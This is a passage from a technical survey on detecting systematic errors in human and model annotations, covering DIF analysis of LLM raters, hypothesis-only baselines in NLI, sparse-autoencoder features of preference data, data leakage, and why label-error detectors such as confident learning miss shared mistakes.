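Language models can take the place of one group of raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer the same ten questions and fixed the comments' hatefulness scores at the values estimated from human ratings. On the 70 reference comments, all nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they more readily rated comments as hateful.

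In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's answers differed significantly from what its general threshold predicted. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech overall, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people, promoted violence or called for genocide. The researchers suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally.

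They also tested 14 target identities on 5,990 comments and found significant departures in 82 of 126 combinations of model and identity. Chance would produce only about 13 at the 10% level, the loosest marked in the paper. All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than expected when a comment targeted Muslims.

Ordinary checks could have missed much of this. A scale fitted to the models' ratings alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.916). The models also agreed well with one another about violence (alpha 0.758), even though the estimated steps between the five answers to that question were out of order.

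This study uses the human scale as its anchor, so the results measure how far the models depart from human ratings, not from the truth. The models may be oversensitive to comments about Muslims, or the human annotators may have underrated such comments, in which case more accurate models would produce the same result. The nine models may also share errors because they were trained on overlapping text, and the human annotators may share errors too.

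### Preference pairs

DIF analysis of preference pairs appears to be rare, and there may be no published example. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it for detecting when raters interpret a question differently, which consistency checks miss, but they did not run such an analysis. They say that if raters disagree because their values differ, a developer might reasonably give different users different answers, but if raters have understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

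DIF analysis is harder to apply to choices between two answers partly because severity has no obvious counterpart there. A rater can be strict about offensive posts, but choosing A over B is neither strict nor lenient when the order is random. The analyst first has to recode the choices in terms of a trait. For example, she could record whether a rater picked the more detailed answer, and match raters on how often they do so in other pairs. A pair shows DIF if specialists choose its more detailed answer less often than matched crowd workers do, perhaps because the extra detail is wrong.

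Most preference data also lack the ratings needed for these tests. Even MultiPref, which keeps the specialists' and crowd workers' votes apart, has only two raters per group on each pair, far too few to test any single pair. An analyst could pool similar pairs, such as all those about chemistry, and test them as a bundle. Exam developers use a method called SIBTEST to do this with sets of related questions.

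Even a clear result would not identify the cause. Wallin and Huang suggest reviewing the content of flagged items and interviewing people about how they understood those items. For preference pairs, that would mean asking a few specialists and a few crowd workers to explain their choices on the pairs where the two groups disagree.

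## Searching the labels for patterns tied to irrelevant features

If a feature that should not affect the label predicts it, raters may be relying on that feature. Searching for such patterns requires only the items and their final labels, so the owner of a finished data set can do it immediately. Differential item functioning analysis, by contrast, requires several labels per item and a record of who gave them, which most preference data lack.

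Suppose raters mark 70% of answers with bullet points as true, and 60% of answers without them. A pattern search measures only this 10-point gap. If both kinds of answer are true equally often, the raters' errors account for all 10 points. If answers with bullet points are true 6 points more often, perhaps because better chatbots use them, errors account for the other 4. The difference-in-differences calculation described earlier used experts to measure the real difference, whereas a pattern search relies on the analyst's assumption about what is irrelevant.

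### Classifiers that get only half the item

A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier that learns to predict labels from a part of each item that should not be enough to determine them. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task in *VariErr NLI*. Raters judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), so someone who reads only the hypothesis should usually have to guess the label.

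Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten data sets and did better than guessing the most common label on six of them. Hypothesis-only classifiers are still used as baselines, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

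The SNLI labels are still mostly correct. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many used the same tricks, adding words such as "nobody" or "never" to contradict the caption and adding a purpose to write something possibly true. The guidelines may have encouraged this, because their example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The first sentence does follow from the caption, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that such patterns do not make any particular example incorrect, but they do make tests too easy. A leading model of the time was right on 93% of the SNLI test items that the hypothesis-only classifier also got right, and on 73% of the rest.

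An analyst can often separate the writers' habits from the raters' errors by checking whether the text or the label came first. In SNLI, workers started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. In other collections, a program paired existing or generated sentences and workers then labelled the pairs, so the labels cannot have shaped the text. The figures below come from Poliak and colleagues.

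| Data set | Which came first | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Accuracy of the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Text | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Text | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Text | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The gains are much smaller where the text came first, although Poliak and colleagues see no general trend by method of construction. Even these small gains do not clearly come from rater errors. SciTail contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A rater who knows this might say that it follows from a passage that never mentions it, and other raters would probably make the same mistake. But a science text is also more likely to support true statements than false ones, so a classifier that recognises true statements would do well even if every rater were careful.

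*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also predict labels well on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI, so the models' writing patterns may be more similar to one another than to people's.

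In most preference pairs, chatbots write both answers before a rater chooses between them. If a feature of the answers predicts the choice, raters are responding either to that feature or to something that accompanies it.

### Finding the features automatically

A partial-input baseline can reveal a pattern without identifying the feature behind it. The usual alternative is to list suspected features, such as length or flattery, and test each one, but this can't find features nobody suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives candidate features from the data, using a five-step method.

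1. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtract the list for answer B from the list for answer A.
2. Train a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each input from a few components out of a fixed set. Here the set has 32 components, called features, and a pair uses four of them on average. Each feature j gets a value z_j, which is positive if A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if the feature plays no part.
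3. Show a language model five pairs with very high values of a feature and ask it to describe the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Repeat this with other pairs and keep the best of five descriptions.
4. Check the description's *fidelity*. A second language model judges which answer in 300 other pairs fits the description better, and the researchers correlate its judgments with z_j. They discard the feature unless the correlation is statistically significant after a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests.
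5. Estimate how the feature relates to people's choices, using the model

P(rater chooses A) = σ(α + β_j × z_j + γ × ℓ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from looking important merely because it makes answers longer.

The first four steps do not use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying for labels and learn which preferences the pairs could reveal. If both answers in every pair are polite, a developer cannot tell from the choices whether raters reward politeness.

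On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed the fidelity check, compared with 4.9 for principal component analysis, a simpler method. But the check is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a description with that correlation explains only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33, which corresponds to 11%. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures a feature fully and recommend reading examples before relying on one.

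### What the search found

The researchers applied the method to seven preference data sets. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair in which raters chose A above a random pair in which they chose B. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's gain over chance. The paper reports 67%, presumably by averaging the shares for the separate data sets. One data set also included raters' written reasons for their choices. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, a language model matched the reason to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

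| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

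LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The change in win rate is an answer's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other answer, minus its win rate when it has less, with the difference in length held fixed. Since the order of answers is random, +19 points means the answer with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of the time, and −31 means a refusal wins about 34.5%. The Markdown figure is close to the 57% from the small experiment described earlier, in which two people chose between formatted and plain answers.

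Movva and colleagues looked at pairs with high values of the refusal feature and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often produced unsafe content. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. As with the Great Wall answer, these choices become errors only when a developer uses them for another purpose, here to teach a chatbot how to behave. Refusal is highly relevant to that purpose, but the visitors' preference is the opposite of what the developer wants.

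To see how much these labels affect a model, the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of them, starting with the pairs where the feature was strongest, and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 37 percentage points as "+37%". Scores on the other parts of the test barely changed. The same reversal would also change LMArena's chatbot ranking. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on its Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

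The improvement shows that a small group of labels had a large effect on the reward model. It is weaker evidence that every reversed label was wrong, because the researchers reversed the labels in bulk and the safety test gives higher scores for following the policy they applied.

### Preferences written as principles

Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use another method to produce a readable summary. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues instead start from a set of preference pairs and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

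An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), describes the algorithm. A language model reads the pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices and discards those that predict badly. Findeis and colleagues use it to find biases in human feedback, among other things.

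Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five collections, taking ten features from each method per collection. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering directly and with specifics, and on LMArena none captured the preference for Markdown or for unsafe answers. However, the researchers were testing their own method against another, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, the two tied at eight significant features each. When the researchers put both sets into a single regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method finds some things that the other misses.

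A flat list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them, so *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is not yet a procedure for making decisions. If a constitution contains both "prefer concise answers" and "prefer thorough answers", the two will conflict on many pairs, and the language model has to fall back on its own judgment. If that judgment resembles the raters', the constitution will reproduce their choices well without explaining them. An analyst can check for this by measuring how many of the raters' choices the model reproduces without a constitution.

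### Chance findings

As in DIF analysis, some tests will be significant by chance. If none of 200 irrelevant features affects the labels, testing each at the 5% level will flag about ten of them. If 30 do affect the labels and the tests detect all 30, the other 170 will still produce about 8.5 false positives, so about 22% of the reported patterns would be false.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for 200 tests to 0.025%, which makes even one false find unlikely but misses weaker patterns. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200, and reports the first k features. If k is 40, the threshold is 1%. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false finds among the reported features, called the *false discovery rate*, to 5% or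 less. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses another method, *knockoffs*. The analyst builds an artificial copy of each feature that behaves like the original but has no connection of its own to the outcome, and trusts a feature only if its link to the outcome is clearly stronger than its copy's.

How a method finds its features affects how much correction the analyst needs. Movva and colleagues derive their features from the answers alone, so the raters' choices cannot have influenced which features the method proposed. When a language model proposes principles after reading the choices, those principles already fit the pairs it read, so only other pairs can provide a fair test.

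In large collections, trivial patterns are a bigger problem than patterns that arise by chance. With 100,000 pairs, if the preferred item has a given feature 50.5% of the time, the result is more than three standard errors from 50%. The pattern is probably real, but correcting it would change almost nothing, so the analyst should rank features by effect size rather than p-value.

### Patterns with another cause

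Movva and colleagues state that they cannot be sure their features cause people's choices. A feature can predict a choice because it tends to occur with whatever people really respond to.

Suppose that strong chatbots use Markdown in 80% of their answers and weak ones in 20%, and that raters ignore Markdown but choose the strong chatbot's answer 65% of the time. When a strong chatbot meets a weak one, only the strong one uses Markdown in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and only the weak one does in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Among pairs with one formatted answer, the formatted answer wins

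(0.64 × 0.65 + 0.04 × 0.35) / 0.68 = 63%

of the time, a larger advantage than the one in LMArena, though no rater cares about formatting. An analyst who knows which chatbot wrote each answer can check for this by comparing pairs from the same two chatbots. In the example, the strong chatbot wins 65% of the time with or without Markdown. Other hidden causes may remain, such as the kind of question, and the way to settle the matter is an experiment that changes only the formatting, as in the section on invariance tests.

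In Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about people's values, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. Raters were probably penalising answers for going off topic, which is good judgment. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The pattern can still do harm, because a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

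Labels can also follow the time at which a response was posted. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 42 tasks in which a model predicts how people received a text, such as whether readers upvoted a joke or a conference accepted a paper. In 411,604 pairs of answers from a mathematics forum, where both answers in a pair responded to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67.3% of the time and the longer answer 52.9% of the time. An early answer may collect more votes because more people see it, or because it comes from someone who knows the subject well enough to reply at once.

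Spangher and colleagues call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the labels without capturing what the labels are meant to measure. They first look for features that carry information from outside the text and features that merely accompany others, then ask a language model whether each remaining feature reflects the quality of the work. They tested the procedure by planting false clues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of successful jokes and 15% of unsuccessful ones, and it caught all of them. Catching a planted clue is easier than deciding whether length is spurious or a real merit. They acknowledge that controlling for such a feature changes what the analyst measures. Movva and colleagues' control for length has the same effect. If raters overrate long answers, this control hides the error, and the analyst has to remove the control to see the pattern.

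### Leaks from building the data

Some patterns come from the people who assembled the data, not from the item writers or the raters. *Leakage* means that information about the label has entered the input by a route that would not exist in real use.

Spangher and colleagues withdrew one of their own tasks because an irrelevant feature predicted its labels. The task used claims from American patent applications, and a claim was positive if the examiner had rejected it. Each claim came with eight earlier documents for the model to compare it with. For a rejected claim, one of the eight was the document the examiner had cited, and the rest were fillers from the same technical class. For other claims, all eight were fillers. The cited document was therefore present for 99.66% of the positive claims and none of the negative ones. Its presence alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.998, and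 it was in the last position 86.6% of the time. A model could learn to spot the odd document out, or to read only the last one, without judging whether the claim was new.

A pattern this strong should make an analyst suspect a leak, since people rarely follow any habit so strictly. Weaker leaks are easier to mistake for rater bias. In mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, a program adds "Merged by Bors" to the titles of contributions that the maintainers accept. The title alone predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.978, and 0.794 after the researchers removed the phrase. On the mathematics forum, the words "added" and "edit" predicted a well-received answer, because people return to edit their answers after the votes come in. An analyst can rule out many leaks by checking whether a feature existed when the rater made the judgment.

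Leaks can also exaggerate how predictable the labels are. One model predicted government agencies' responses to public comments with an AUC of 0.893, but the AUC fell to 0.602 when the researchers no longer split comments on the same proposed rule between the training and test data.

The patent data contain a pattern that does point to the raters. Spangher and colleagues calculated the share of each examiner's other applications that ended in a patent. This measure of leniency predicted an application's outcome better than simple models based on its text did (AUC 0.681 against 0.654–0.658). Part of the difference between examiners may be legitimate, because they specialise, and the examining department alone gives an AUC of 0.607. But the result is a reason to have a second examiner judge a random sample, especially since each application has only one examiner, so nobody can measure agreement.

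### Features that nobody can name

A search can miss features because it stopped too early. Spangher and colleagues estimate this loss by a method that ecologists use to count animals they have not caught. If a large share of the criteria proposed in the latest round are new, many more probably remain. With μ as that share and G as the improvement in AUC from the latest round, they put the value of the criteria still missing at no more than about

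G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the latest round improved the AUC by 0.01 and 20% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most about 0.0025. This estimate assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first, so it would be too low if they had missed a rare but important one.

Other features stay hidden because people cannot put them into words. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, raising the number of named criteria from 8 to 144 increased the AUC for predicting upvotes from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated limit of 0.668. A model trained on the stories themselves reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after the researchers allowed for spurious features. The remaining gap of about 0.06 reflects something in the stories that none of the criteria captured. Across several tasks, two people compared texts with large and small gaps and often mentioned clear writing, surprising endings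 and novelty. These sound like matters of taste, but an analyst cannot decide whether a feature should count without being able to describe it.

Such a search would probably miss the Great Wall answer. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a text is correct. The method may not distinguish a fluent false claim from a fluent true one. If both answers in a pair repeat the misconception, raters' choices between them cannot show that they believe it.

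## Why detectors trained on the labels miss shared errors

A pattern search finds features that predict the labels, but not which labels are wrong. A *label-error detector* tries to find the wrong ones by training a model to predict the labels and flagging those to which the model gives a low probability. If photographs of a certain kind are usually labeled "dog", one labeled "cat" will stand out. The method needs only one label per item, so it works on data sets that don't record individual raters. But the model learns from the same labels it checks, so it flags unusual labels and can miss wrong labels that are common for that kind of item.

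### Confident learning step by step

The best-known detector is *confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. Suppose a company has 1,000 scanned pages, 500 labeled "letter" and 500 labeled "memo".

1. Get *out-of-sample* predictions. Split the pages into five parts, train a model on four and let it predict the fifth, then repeat until every page has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. This matters because models memorise. Image models that Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained for 40 passes through the data came to predict 99–100% of the wrong labels in their own training sets.
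2. Set a confidence threshold for each class. The threshold for "memo" is the average probability of "memo" over all pages with that label, say 0.80. For "letter" it might be 0.70, because letters are harder to recognise.
3. Count given labels against likely labels. A page with the label "letter" and a memo probability of at least 0.80 counts as a likely memo. Pages that reach neither threshold are left out.
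4. Scale the counts up to the full collection.
5. Rank the pages by *margin*, the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flag as many of the lowest as step 4 estimates to be wrong.

| | Likely letter | Likely memo | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "letter" | 360 | 40 | 100 |
| Label "memo" | 10 | 390 | 100 |

Of the 400 counted pages labeled "letter", 10% are likely memos, which implies 50 memos among all 500 pages with that label. The same calculation gives about 12 wrong labels among the pages labeled "memo", so the method flags the 62 pages with the lowest margins.

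Confident learning assumes that label noise depends only on an item's true class. Raters may mislabel memos as letters more often than letters as memos, but they must be equally likely to mislabel every memo. A misconception breaks this assumption because it affects only certain items, such as claims about what astronauts can see.

### When most items of one kind are wrong

Suppose 100 of the memos are on headed paper, and raters label them all "letter" because of the letterhead. The model learns that headed paper means a letter, so it gives these pages a letter probability close to 1 and flags none of them. Out-of-sample prediction doesn't help, because the other four parts of the data contain the same mistake.

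If raters mislabel only 60 of the 100, and nothing on the page distinguishes those 60 from the other 40, the best prediction a model can learn for every such page is 0.6 for "letter" and 0.4 for "memo". The wrong labels then have a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the right ones a margin of −0.2. Since the ranking puts low margins first, the 40 correct labels come before the 60 wrong ones in the list of suspects.

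| Share of these memos with the label "letter" | Margin of wrong labels | Margin of right labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 100% | +1 | None left |

The detector in effect takes a majority vote among the labels of similar items, so, like a panel of raters, it fails where the majority is wrong. A larger data set or a better model only brings its prediction closer to 0.6.

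The company wouldn't learn of the problem from confident learning's estimate of the error rate either. Both 0.6 and 0.4 are below the thresholds in the example, so none of the 100 pages enters the table. If a program then replaced each flagged label with the model's prediction, the error rate on these memos would rise from 60% to 100%. A person who reviews the flags can do better, because if she finds a run of correct labels among them, she can check similar pages that the detector didn't flag.

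### Other detectors, same majority

*Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) surveys 18 detectors for text and groups them by how they work. Most rely in some way on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

| Family | It flags an item when | If every item of a kind has the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | The same words usually have another label elsewhere | The labels never vary |
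| Model-based, including confident learning | A trained model gives its label a low probability | The model predicts the wrong label |
| Training dynamics | The model is slow to learn its label | A consistent mistake is as easy to learn as a fact |
| Proximity | It lies far from items with its label, or near items with mixed labels | Its nearest neighbours have the wrong label too |
| Ensembles | Several models predict another label | All the models learned from the same labels |

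CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts with labelled names, contains both kinds of case. An annotator marked the city of Durban as a person, which a detector should easily catch because Durban is normally a place. Annotators also marked "Japan" as a location where it meant the national football team, although they marked the club Fiorentina as an organisation. If they label every national team as a location, a variation detector will not flag the error.

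The usual tests of detectors partly hide the problem. Three of the nine data sets in the survey contain errors the researchers injected at random, and Klie and colleagues note that such errors are often easier to spot than human ones. In two more, IMDb and CoNLL-2003, the known errors are those an earlier detector flagged and people confirmed. Any mistake the earlier detector missed counts as a correct label, so flagging it would lower a new detector's score.

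### Ten benchmark test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made confident learning widely known with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They ran it on ten standard collections of images, text and audio, and showed the items it flagged to Mechanical Turk workers. For the two largest collections, they showed only a random sample of the flagged items. Five workers saw each item and chose the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

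Workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, ranging from 15 of 100 in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 275 of 307 in AudioSet (sounds). The confirmed errors averaged at least 3.3% of the labels, and made up about 6% in the image benchmark ImageNet.

The crowd's confirmations are doubtful. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) repeated the check on IMDb film reviews and Amazon product reviews, with a qualification test, hidden control questions and better pay. Workers confirmed 725 of the 1,310 IMDb flags in the first check and 541 in the second. On 100 reviews that experts also judged, the workers' answers matched the experts' 52 times in the first check and 72 times in the second.

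Northcutt and colleagues list correct labels that their detector wrongly flagged, including one for a photograph that shows only part of an old sewing machine and an "airplane" label for a view from the cockpit. They trace such failures to errors in the predicted probabilities. If the probability of the true class is too low, it misses its threshold and the detector overlooks a wrong label. If the probability of some other class is too high, the detector can flag a correct label.

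Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about one flagged and one unflagged from each class, to find out what the detector had missed. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, the detector missed errors in about 14% of ImageNet, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the total error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. By these figures the detector found roughly a quarter of the errors. Most of the errors it missed are images that fit both the given label and the model's alternative. If only images where the experts chose the alternative count as errors, the detector found about 40% of them.

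The same research gives early evidence that models learn shared errors. On the 1,428 ImageNet images that workers had relabelled, the large model NASNet predicted the original wrong label 19.6% of the time and the small model ResNet-18 only 6.5%, although NASNet is far more accurate on ImageNet overall. Neither model had trained on these images, so NASNet must have learned the mistakes from similar images in the training set. The comparison may favour ResNet-18, because an image entered the relabelled set only if workers agreed with an alternative label that a related model, ResNet-50, had proposed.

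### 400,000 scanned documents

Measuring how many errors a detector misses requires checking the labels it passes, and hardly anyone checks a whole data set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an exception. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents. Its 400,000 pages fall into 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé, and come from American tobacco company files that litigation made public.

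The makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach first had to write some. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what they found. Where two categories overlapped, they mostly followed the existing majority. Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read and 3.8% of the invoices, so they ruled that a cheque belongs under "budget". Under the opposite rule, the cheques labelled "budget" would have counted as errors, rather than those labelled "invoice". Their standard therefore comes partly from the labels they used it to check, and a category that the archive had misapplied throughout would look correct.

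Seven undergraduate volunteers then checked every page over about two years. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages, each from a single category, and marked whether each page met that category's criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers. The volunteers also knew the existing label, as workers do with a pre-filled answer, so the procedure probably missed some errors. Their Fleiss's kappa on a sample of 1,500 pages was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

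The review found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong:

- 5.2% of pages fit none of the 16 categories.
- 3.8% belong in a different category.
- 1.5% fit two or more categories.

Another 1.0% stayed unresolved. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the letters that moved to another category were memos. The error rate was 9.8% in an earlier sample of 16,000 training pages and 10.5% in the full review of all 320,000. The gap is larger than sampling error, and Larson and Leach suggest that people notice some errors only after seeing a great many pages. Press releases, for instance, appear under both "news article" and "presentation".

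These errors barely hurt the models' scores. The best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%, so that model disagrees with about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The review found 4,317 of those labels to be wrong, so the model must have reproduced at least 3,837 of them, or 89%. Memorization explains part of this, because about 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set.

Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the test pages with 11 models trained on the original labels. For this comparison they also counted the 402 unresolved labels as wrong, which makes 11.8% of the test set.

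| | Confident learning, range over 11 models | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0–6.0% | 11.8% |
| Share of pages flagged | 2.2–6.6% | |
| Flagged pages whose label was wrong | 40–57% | |
| Wrong labels that the method found | 10.5–22.8% | All, by definition |

The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest wrong labels (10.5%). We would expect this if better models learn the archive's mistakes more thoroughly, but the pattern is loose, since the least accurate model found only 16.4%. Among letters, where 31% of the test labels were wrong, the detectors flagged 5.6% of pages.

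The letters also show why an overall error rate can mislead. By the review's counts, only about one memo in eight has the label "letter". If those errors fell on memos at random, a model would give most mislabelled memos a high memo probability and flag them. Larson and Leach attribute the missed errors to the archive applying unclear boundaries in the same way throughout, so that a model can learn which kinds of memo end up under "letter". Careful people may also disagree about some of the missed errors.

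The archive includes placeholder pages for images that are not available online. These pages belong in no category, but most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. A detector that flags every disagreement between the predictions and the labels would flag the 11 placeholders with other labels and miss the 43 labeled "advertisement".

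### Errors made by people and errors made by a program

Researchers often test detectors by changing some correct labels at random, which produces the scattered errors that detectors handle best. Chong and colleagues built a harder test from mistakes that people had really made. They used two data sets with labels of different quality for the same items:

- TweetNLP records the part of speech of every word in 1,827 tweets. Seventeen experts made the original labels, and crowd workers later labelled the same words.
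- SNLI contains the sentence pairs described in the previous section. About a tenth of them have labels from five people.

In one version of TweetNLP, the researchers replaced 5% of the expert labels with dissenting labels, mostly by copying a particular worker's mistakes. In another, they used the crowd's majority label for every word, which differs from the expert label on about 20% of words. The majority's mistakes are the closest thing to shared errors in the experiment.

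Their detector is simpler than confident learning. It takes a language model already trained on a large body of other text, trains it further on the task, and ranks new items by *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the given label. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3. Averaging three such models worked slightly better than using one.

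The table compares this detector with confident learning applied to a smaller model. *Average precision* summarises how many of the items near the top of the list are real errors, and a random order has an average precision equal to the error rate. The accuracy figures come from models trained on the noisy labels.

| | Individual workers' mistakes (5%) | Crowd-majority mistakes (20%) |
|---|---|---|
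| Average precision, random order | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average precision, confident learning | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Average precision, three pretrained models | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy against noisy test labels | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy against expert labels | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| After cleaning: accuracy against test labels | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| After cleaning: accuracy against expert labels | 93.0% | 82.0% |

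Checking the top 10% of the pretrained models' list uncovered 88% of the individual workers' mistakes. For mistakes in the crowd's majority labels, checking the top 41% uncovered 65%, while a random check of that size would uncover 41%.

With majority mistakes, the noisy test labels overstate accuracy by about 7 points, because the model repeats the crowd's mistakes and is scored as correct. The researchers used the detector to choose the most suspicious validation and test labels and replaced the wrong ones with expert labels, but the overstatement shrank by less than a point. Cleaning had little effect because it mainly repairs labels that differ from the model's prediction, and the inflated score comes from wrong labels that match it.

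Testing with random errors would have made the problem look much less serious. When Chong and colleagues changed labels uniformly or by class, accuracy against the expert labels stayed high even at high noise levels, and the wrong labels stood out with high losses. As they introduced more human mistakes, true accuracy fell steadily, but measured accuracy appeared to rise on the harder versions. The crowd-majority mistakes had the losses closest to those of correct labels.

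### What detectors catch, and when pretraining helps

Detectors work well on even frequent errors if those errors are a minority among similar items. Li and colleagues tested several detectors on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by crowd workers. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but the right label is presumably still the most common one for most kinds of picture. Their own method is based on which parts of a trained network a label would change, rather than on the label's probability. With the better of two networks, it flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. Confident learning ranked the labels about as well but needed four more training runs. The work is a preliminary preprint. The method compares each item with averages over items that share its given label, so a mistake that covers a whole kind of item could distort those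 averages too.

Detectors can also save reviewers time on data where the detectors miss most errors. In the RVL-CDIP test, a reviewer who checked the 4,719 most suspicious pages would find that 35–40% of their labels were wrong, about three times the share in a random sample. She would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate, as described in the section on expert re-annotation.

Pretraining a model on other data only partly solves this problem. Before it sees the suspect labels, the model may represent a memo on headed paper as similar to other memos. If headed memos are a small share of all memos, and training on the suspect labels is brief, the model may still predict "memo" for them and flag the wrong labels. With longer training, its predictions move towards the 0.6 and 0.4 in the labels. Chong and colleagues saw pretrained models drift quickly towards the crowd's systematic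 errors. Li and colleagues, whose networks were also pretrained on other images, found that after two passes through the data, plain loss separated right labels from wrong ones well, but after 40 passes it did so much less well.

An analyst can keep more of that independence by training the detector on expert labels for other items of the same kind, or by using a language model that judges labels without training on them, which the next section covers. Some proximity detectors compare texts using a model that never trained on the suspect labels. They can flag the headed memos as unlike most letters if these memos are a small part of the "letter" category. But a pretrained model can learn the same misconception from its own training text. If that text often repeats that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon, the model may give the wrong label a high probability without training on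 any rater's answers.

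## Using AI critics on human-approved data

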